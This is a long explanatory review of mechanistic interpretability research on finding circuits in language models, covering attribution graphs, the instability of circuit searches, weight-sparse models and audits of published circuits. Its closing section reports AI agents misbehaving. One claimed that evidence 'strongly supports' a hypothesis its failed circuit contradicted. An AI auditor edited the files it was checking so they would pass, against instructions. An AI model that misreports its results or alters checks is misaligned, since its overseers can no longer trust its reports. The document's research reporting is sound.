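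Quoting 0.80 and 0.61 as the method's average scores would be wrong, and these scores are even less informative about Haiku. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's, so error nodes probably account for more of the computation in Haiku's graphs.

Pruning lowers completeness further, typically by about 20%. The paper gives more detail for one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym for the "International Advanced Security Group":

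| Influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes is too many to take in at a glance, and the published diagrams contain far fewer boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams for completeness. The diagrams omit uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic, so a low score would partly reflect sensible omissions. The diagrams most readers remember therefore have no completeness score.

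The 0.72 is a rank correlation between the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features and the change in the later feature when the team ablated the earlier one, which they did for every feature in each graph. The graphs evidently contain real information about which features affect which. However, the intervention covers a short range of layers, where direct effects almost have to agree with the graph, so the test itself may guarantee some of the correlation.

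The last row reports a broader test of the mechanism. The researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way and compared their responses. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, while its size could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders did worse on size, even though they imitate the MLPs more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their accounts may be right at a very coarse level but have substantial room to improve. Long causal chains warrant particular caution because they depend on predictions across many layers, which were the least accurate.

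### Failures that the team published

The companion paper describes prompts on which the method failed. One, an example of induction, was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Earlier researchers had explained this step in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the new method could be seen as a regression here.

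The team had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified that option as correct. The team investigated manually and found three features that fire on correct answers. They showed that these features were crucial to the choice, but the rest of their explanation was conjecture.

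In a third case, Haiku refused a harmful request that had been garbled to get around its safeguards. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team could see the features that led to the refusal but could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. This limits the method's use for studying attacks on a model, because attackers often use unusual text.

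A readable graph can still leave a step unexplained. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph showed one path from the name and another from the word "sport". The graph is useful for seeing what happens after the model looks up Jordan, but it doesn't explain the lookup itself, which the Google DeepMind team had also been unable to explain. The graph puts the recognition of Jordan in a single box, which holds features for "Michael", for other celebrities and for unrelated concepts. One of these features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to be involved in this step, as Google DeepMind had found.

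Feature labels were also less reliable than the diagrams suggest. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. In arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found many labelling mistakes they had made by reading example passages alone. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They suspected that their labels were worse for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, where no such check exists.

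### Attention and the open tools

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the first two failures. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on the features there and the features at the current position. They split this score into a sum over pairs:

score = sum of (activity of current feature × activity of earlier feature × weight of the pair)

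Further terms account for errors and fixed biases. The largest terms show what made the head attend where it did. The team also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. This mechanism is more complex than matching one "Aunt" to another, and Kamath and colleagues warn that even their more detailed account of a similar prompt is a dramatic oversimplification.

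Anthropic's researchers made less progress on the multiple-choice question. The heads that picked the letter attended to the "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. But error nodes still hid how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had left much the same step unexplained in Chinchilla.

The method also produced a result the researchers had not expected, so they were not just finding what they were looking for. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded if the object and the colour matched, and others if they clashed. The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

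To identify the heads responsible, the team replaced its transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but this made the connections through MLP layers harder to calculate and possibly specific to one prompt. The new method probably gives satisfying insight on some prompts where the old one failed, but only a new count of attempts would show how far the success rate has risen above a quarter.

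By then, other groups could try the original method. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had built an open library, circuit-tracer, with Decode Research. Anthropic released it and used it on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the tools, but as with the thousands of circuits from Marks and colleagues, this is not a count of explanations.

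In the same month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published a joint review of the replications. Several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, including the intermediate "Texas" step, which appeared in Gemma-2-2B alongside the shortcut from Dallas. The behaviours were mostly less interesting than those in Haiku because the models were smaller. The replications are evidence that the method works for researchers outside the team that invented it, but weaker evidence about how often it works, since the Dallas prompt was already a known success.

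The review added some limitations:

- In many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits.
- A graph describes one calculation, such as 57 + 39, and not the general procedure for adding two numbers.
- Transcoders can break up regular structure in a model. Other researchers had found that models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table.

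The review also reports training a replacement for GPT-2 directly on the original's predictions to make it behave more like the original. The gap between the two models' predictions (their KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore imitate a model's outputs better while leaving a little more of the computation to error nodes.

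Since then, researchers have worked on the remaining gaps in attention and on reducing the manual labour. Neuronpedia now supports OpenMOSS's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, which have interpretable units for attention as well as MLPs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. An accompanying post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports averages of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two circuits for capital cities. The post expresses low confidence that the approach would extend to long reasoning.

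### Circuits made of neurons

All this work assumed that neurons were too hard to interpret to serve as the parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activities together. Measuring the activities before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

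On the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. They also scored nearly perfectly on the same undemanding completeness test. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons to explain only half the performance of the much smaller Pythia-70M. A circuit made of neurons also avoids the errors a transcoder introduces, because the neurons are the model's own parts. If the result holds for other tasks, some of the uninterpretable activity in attribution graphs comes from the tools and not the model.

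Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of the same Llama model. Their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the categories from the study of Haiku. They call the match striking because both the model and the units were different. It is less striking given that they knew which categories to expect when they picked the 23, and that more than nine-tenths of the neurons do not appear in the diagram.

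Their interventions are better evidence. Altering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in line with each group's supposed role, although the team chose the strength of each intervention. Altering the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, had no such effect. The team also changed the activity of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions, and in most cases this was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. At least this part of the account was therefore not specific to Dallas.

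A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. In the agreement tasks, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), by the same researchers, automates the grouping and description of neurons. This should reduce the need to pick 23 neurons out of 257 by hand, if the automatic descriptions are accurate for the other 234.

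## How a reported circuit depends on the analysts' choices

Selection can continue after a researcher has chosen a model and a behaviour. Automatic searches return different circuits for the same behaviour when the settings change, and the researcher decides which circuit to report. Miller and colleagues showed that such settings can also greatly change the faithfulness score of a single fixed circuit.

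A researcher who runs such a search has to decide:

- which prompts to use and how to word them
- how to corrupt each prompt, for example by swapping a name
- what to substitute for an ablated part
- how to estimate each connection's effect and combine the estimates across prompts
- which metric to score the behaviour with
- how many connections to keep
- which random seed to use, which can determine the sample of prompts or the starting point of the search

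Each of the seven questions has several defensible answers. Even three answers per question would allow 3⁷, or 2,187, different analyses of the same behaviour.

### Resampled prompts and changed settings

To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index:

overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The score ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 100 connections each that have 72 in common score 72/128, or 0.56.

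Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found an average overlap of the same size when they resampled only the prompts. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. Their search used edge attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates each connection's effect from a gradient (a rate of change), much as Marks and colleagues did for features.

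Some of the instability was present even without the faster estimates. When the team patched each connection of GPT-2 small individually, a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the faster estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. The team then created 100 datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and repeated the search on each. It also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts.

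| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling disturbs the circuits more than rewording does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, even though individual connections appear and disappear. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

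Changing the method had larger effects. For the greater-than task in the chat version of Llama, six of seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. These six circuits had between 10 and 28 connections, and two overlapped with the most typical circuit by less than 0.10. A researcher could have reported any of the six with nearly the same score.

The Mary-and-John results for that model are less worrying than they look, because the circuits had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor could easily differ from one another, and a careful researcher would not publish them.

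Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that their measure treats all connections alike, so minor connections that change from run to run could hide a stable core.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied all of these choices together for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and fixed the main analyses in advance. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give the same account.

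The rule for choosing circuit size yielded no circuit for 52% of 15,840 combinations of settings. A fixed program briefly described each of the remaining 7,561 circuits by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two circuits picked at random had different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description, a large circuit mainly in early layers, applied to 41% of the circuits, and the next most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, applied to 28%.

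Agreeing on one setting would not have solved the problem:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of analyses that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Metric | 59% |
| Ablation | 70% |
| Search objective | 70% |
| Size threshold | 71% |
| Corruption | 71% |
| Prompt wording | 72% |
| Seed | 73% |

The seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference here, whereas Méloux and colleagues found that resampling prompts changed their results considerably. They compared individual connections, and a circuit can lose many connections without moving from late layers to early ones.

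Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection circuit has an overlap of only 0.001. Pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all comparisons, so the median overlap of 0.04 overstates how much the analyses conflict. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of conflicting statements fell to 27%.

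Random circuits of matching sizes conflicted 42% of the time, so the searches found real information about the model. Before the adjustment for size, random circuits had looked more stable than the discovered ones, but only because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always yields the same statement.

The 73% figure covers the full range of analysts' choices, including the size of the circuit, which they choose at least indirectly. But few researchers would treat a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 as rival accounts of a mechanism, so 27% is the better guide for analysts who agree on a size. Even 27% is too much disagreement for a legal filing. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

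### Different mechanisms or different pictures of one

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the circuits they found perform the same computation despite having few connections in common. They tested induction on sequences of unrelated words in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The rule was the same in every condition, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixed control. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

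At first the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model, and in every model circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, so even repeated searches within a band agreed on only a little over half of their connections.

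The team then tested whether the differences mattered. If the connections found only on rare words did something special for rare words, adding them to the connections shared by all conditions should help mainly on rare words. The researchers measured

transfer = (average gain in accuracy on other conditions) / (gain on the condition where the search found the connections)

In the largest model, such connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer of 97%. The lowest transfer for any model was 81%. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly.

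In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the team copied the full model's internal values at the last token from one sequence into another and checked whether the model gave the source sequence's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same frequency band.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also ran them on models where they knew one existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific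 to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of diagrams. Overlap alone is a poor guide in either direction, since Franco and colleagues found the reverse case, in which the same head received different signals on different prompts. To establish that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher needs evidence that each fails on the other's inputs, or that the model's internal states can't substitute for one another. Arguing that they are the same requires tests that have detected a known difference elsewhere.

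Mahale's results seem to contradict this reading. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right about 95% of the time, so their mistakes fell on different prompts. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

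The corresponding figure from Makou and colleagues, agreement on 78% to 93% of examples, is inconclusive because it is not corrected for chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Makou and colleagues' transfer and swapping results are more convincing.

Makou and colleagues kept the method and its threshold fixed for each model and changed only the words, and nearly all their circuits did the task well. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that were right only about half the time. Different ablations damage a model in different ways, so two circuits could make different mistakes even if both contained the same mechanism. The search method may also matter, since circuits found by a relative of edge attribution patching kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the three largest Pythia models, while ACDC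 circuits of the same size kept at least 79%.

Makou and colleagues have shown that different circuits can describe the same mechanism, but not that they usually do. They tested one family of models, mostly on copying, where one would expect a model to process rare and common words in the same way. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar transfer figures, from 94% to 99%. Their searches also kept or dropped each connection at all token positions at once, which could hide differences between positions.

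Many studies select particular connections but score the circuit with every outgoing connection of the components involved, which can also make the circuit look better than it is. Scoring the shared connections this way raised their accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Parts that every task uses

A circuit can also be stable because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

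They wanted to know how much more a task suffered from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit)

| Units and search method | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 89% | 0.7 points |
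| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 4% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG refines edge attribution patching, and RelP replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with a different way of tracing influence back through the network.

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent from one example to the next, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, damaged other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but included different neurons from example to example. In a preliminary test on one model, sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neurons.

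In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLPs, which presumably do general work for any text. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning of the prompt. Components like these pass a necessity test on any task, because removing them breaks the model. A circuit made largely of them could also meet the stability standard of Méloux and colleagues while revealing little about the task. Li and Subramani point out that the overlap may itself be informative, since models may reuse a few general operations for many purposes.

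The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

### Choosing the best of several

A researcher with many possible circuits will naturally report one of the better ones, and this inflates its score even if nobody does anything improper. Suppose a search produces ten candidate circuits, each with a true faithfulness of 0.70. The researcher measures each on a limited set of prompts, so the scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best score averages

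0.70 + 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.78

The selected circuit is no better than the other nine, and its score averages 0.70 when the researcher measures it again on fresh prompts. If the researcher had chosen from 100 candidates, the best initial score would average about 0.83, but the score on fresh prompts would still average 0.70.

Candidate circuits differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one is usually somewhat better than average and keeps some of its lead on new prompts. Scoring all the circuits on the same prompts also tends to make their errors similar, which reduces how much picking the best one inflates its reported score. A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing a circuit on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

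Testing a circuit on new prompts of the same kind does not help if the circuit reaches the right answers differently from the model. A search that tries enough combinations of the model's parts may find such a circuit by chance.

### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many parts.

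In one study, researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which small parts of the model, or nodes, to keep. It replaced the others with their average values and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

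The team had a lot of freedom in its search. It ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune the settings, and reports that results were generally poor at first and then improved dramatically. The three circuits it studied closely were "chosen for their apparent simplicity", and it spent about a day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and records its type, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the unpruned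 model is stronger evidence for a circuit than the circuit's score after pruning.

The pruning algorithm fared worse in a replication on short children's stories by Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Sparse two-layer models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly so on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they did not match what the models were doing:

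- Pruning could produce a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". It needed about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "she" and "he".
- In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token.
- Some nodes changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
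- Circuits could fail on slightly different prompts that the full model handled well.

The last result came from a version of the Mary-and-John task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name, as it should, or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the shortcut and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

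A researcher who ran the pruning once might have published either circuit, and fresh prompts with opposite-gender names would not have revealed the difference.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 study, offers some support for the training. It reports that many single weights in sparse models, including models from both projects, have a meaning researchers can check, unlike those in ordinary models. Another important difference between the replication and the original is that Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later conceded that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

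Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. They argued that replacing nodes with averages was unlikely to make circuits look more interpretable than they are, and they checked that removing a circuit from the model ruined its performance on the task. Someone who appears to belong to their team replied to Drori's post, praised the work and called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". The commenter was surprised that replacing nodes with zeros gave smaller circuits, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but did not dispute the main conclusion.

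Another commenter had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of graph. With enough nodes to remove, a search can pick ones whose effects cancel out to give the right answer. The commenter proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher chooses the nodes to keep and an opposing algorithm searches the rest for nodes whose removal makes the circuit fail. The algorithm would need limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

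## What replications and audits of published circuits found

Drori's replication tested a method for finding circuits. Other researchers have re-examined particular published analyses, or the code, data and labels behind them, to check the original claims.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits. Two were the hard-coded circuits in the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. Earlier researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: the Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits in toy transformers. The team checked each circuit for three properties that an ideal one would have:

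- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round. The team allowed it to win anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score. A relation between them would mean that information about the task remains outside the circuit.
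- Minimality: removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant one usually does. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit.

The hard-coded circuits closely matched the ideal. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests.

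Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail as badly as one that did much worse. The passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes when a test detects no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss faults.

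The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The team could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The Mary-and-John circuit had passed its discoverers' easier minimality test, which examined whole heads rather than individual connections.

Two looser tests showed that the discovered circuits are far from arbitrary by comparing them with random ones. In the first, the circuits from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as their models. This is a lower bar, perhaps because a random circuit is more likely to contain all of a small circuit by chance. In the second, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large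 random circuit from the rest of the model.

Oddly, in the removal test, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when Shi and colleagues substituted values from an altered prompt, but not when they substituted zeros. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

### Worst cases and unseen prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which the Mary-and-John, greater-than and docstring circuits do worst. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. It measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on all million pairs, and looked closely at the ten worst.

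The Mary-and-John circuit had the highest average divergence, 5.15. If the model were certain of a name, a divergence that high would mean the circuit gave the name a probability of only 0.6%. The prompts on which it did worst often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same altered prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not include it. The greater-than circuit had no comparable weakness, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

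This test was harsher than usual because the altered prompts for the Mary-and-John task could change the object and the place, whereas they normally change only the names. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between two names need not explain how it tracks an object such as a necklace. The failures therefore matter more for predicting the model's full output from the circuit than for explaining how it chooses a name.

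*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested published circuits, using the simpler measure of how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 unseen prompts. For the greater-than task, any valid year counted as correct. The table shows these results beside those of the two earlier audits.

| Circuit | Strict tests passed, of three | Average divergence | Largest divergence | Agreement on unseen prompts |
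|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0 | 5.15 | 14.64 | 99.0% |
| Greater-than | 0 | 2.09 | 5.31 | 99.7% |
| Docstring | 1 | 3.91 | 12.07 | 34.0% |
| Induction | 2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Acronyms | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 87.7% |

The greater-than circuit failed every strict test but did best on the other measures. Extra connections make a circuit less minimal, but they don't necessarily make its predictions worse. The Mary-and-John circuit nearly always gave the same answer as the model, but a circuit can do that and still assign the answer a very different probability.

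The docstring circuit, which has only 24 connections, has the worst result of any published circuit here, at 34%. When Geng and colleagues ran four automatic searches for circuits of the same size, the results averaged between 28% and 37%. The original analysts may therefore have chosen too few connections for this test, rather than the wrong ones.

The study mainly tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two equally large circuits. On the four tasks with published circuits, the team compared pairs of circuits found by the same search method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often on unseen prompts. The average loss was only one or two percentage points, and with 100 test prompts some of these reversals are probably noise. Losses were larger when the team swapped connections in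 and out of the published circuits and scored the results with zero ablation. On greater-than, the worse circuit then had the better score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the substituted values, which give the remaining parts of the circuit inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the model's own values outside the circuit, trying up to 50 combinations per case. In 96 cases, at least one combination made the score favour the better circuit, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. This is fairly good evidence for their explanation, although 50 attempts allow many chances of success, and the restored values may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself. Their test of which circuit is better also relies on substituted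 values, and it compares behaviour rather than mechanism.

### Other models, prompts and tools

A result can hold on its original data and weaken elsewhere. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues on prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. One prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had attributed the outcome largely to a few attention heads. When they multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer by five, GPT-2 small's share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Those two heads are the negative heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, and one of them is the copy-suppression head L10H7.

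The reproduction first found an error in the original data. The original study reported keeping only facts that the model could complete correctly, but GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia 6.9B completed 9,137 of its 10,000. With corrected data, the main claims held in both models, and the same intervention raised GPT-2 small's share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. For Pythia, however, neither the original nor the new results supported the claim that models store the fact at the subject of the sentence.

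The findings were weaker outside the original setting:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, altering the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The work may be spread over more heads in this model, or the method for finding influential heads may have missed some.
- When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the fact 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. Rewording the prompt was about as effective as the intervention.
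- The intervention made factual answers the majority in only three subject areas, including cars and computers. Those two supplied over half of the prompts, and their product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

The mix of prompts had therefore made the intervention look more general than it was. Dotsinski and colleagues found an even smaller effect on a second dataset, but only 228 of its prompts passed their filter.

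*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders to trace the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The original analysis, which used a different tool on the same model and task, had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. The transcoders also produced features that favour large numbers, but the features matched the task less neatly. The feature that contributed most to the prediction "18" promoted years above about 60 largely regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. Others promoted even numbers, multiples of five or, contrary to the task, small years.

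Goodfire could not tell whether the model is messier than the original analysis suggested or the transcoder broke up a regular mechanism. Its researchers selected features on a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, so features specific to 11 are unsurprising. They then hand-picked the features that looked clearest or most interesting, so the study does not measure how much of the original circuit held up.

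### AI agents as auditors

In the audit by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project across all 30 projects and 3.35 hours across the ten written by people. An AI system typically took less than 30 minutes on agent-produced projects and about an hour on the human ones. It agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could only read the code and not run it.

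The ten human projects are the most relevant part of the sample for published research, though they cover topics well beyond circuits, such as editing facts and analysing a chess network. They passed 78.9% of the checks on average, slightly more than the agents' projects. One repository lacked the code for two analyses reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

An AI agent tried to replicate the Mary-and-John circuit, but its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents may be repeating conclusions they memorised from the literature.

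The AI auditor caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found and reported 51 that they had missed. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to, and the team had to restrict its access. Its test of whether a finding generalised was lenient, since one successful example on a new model was enough.

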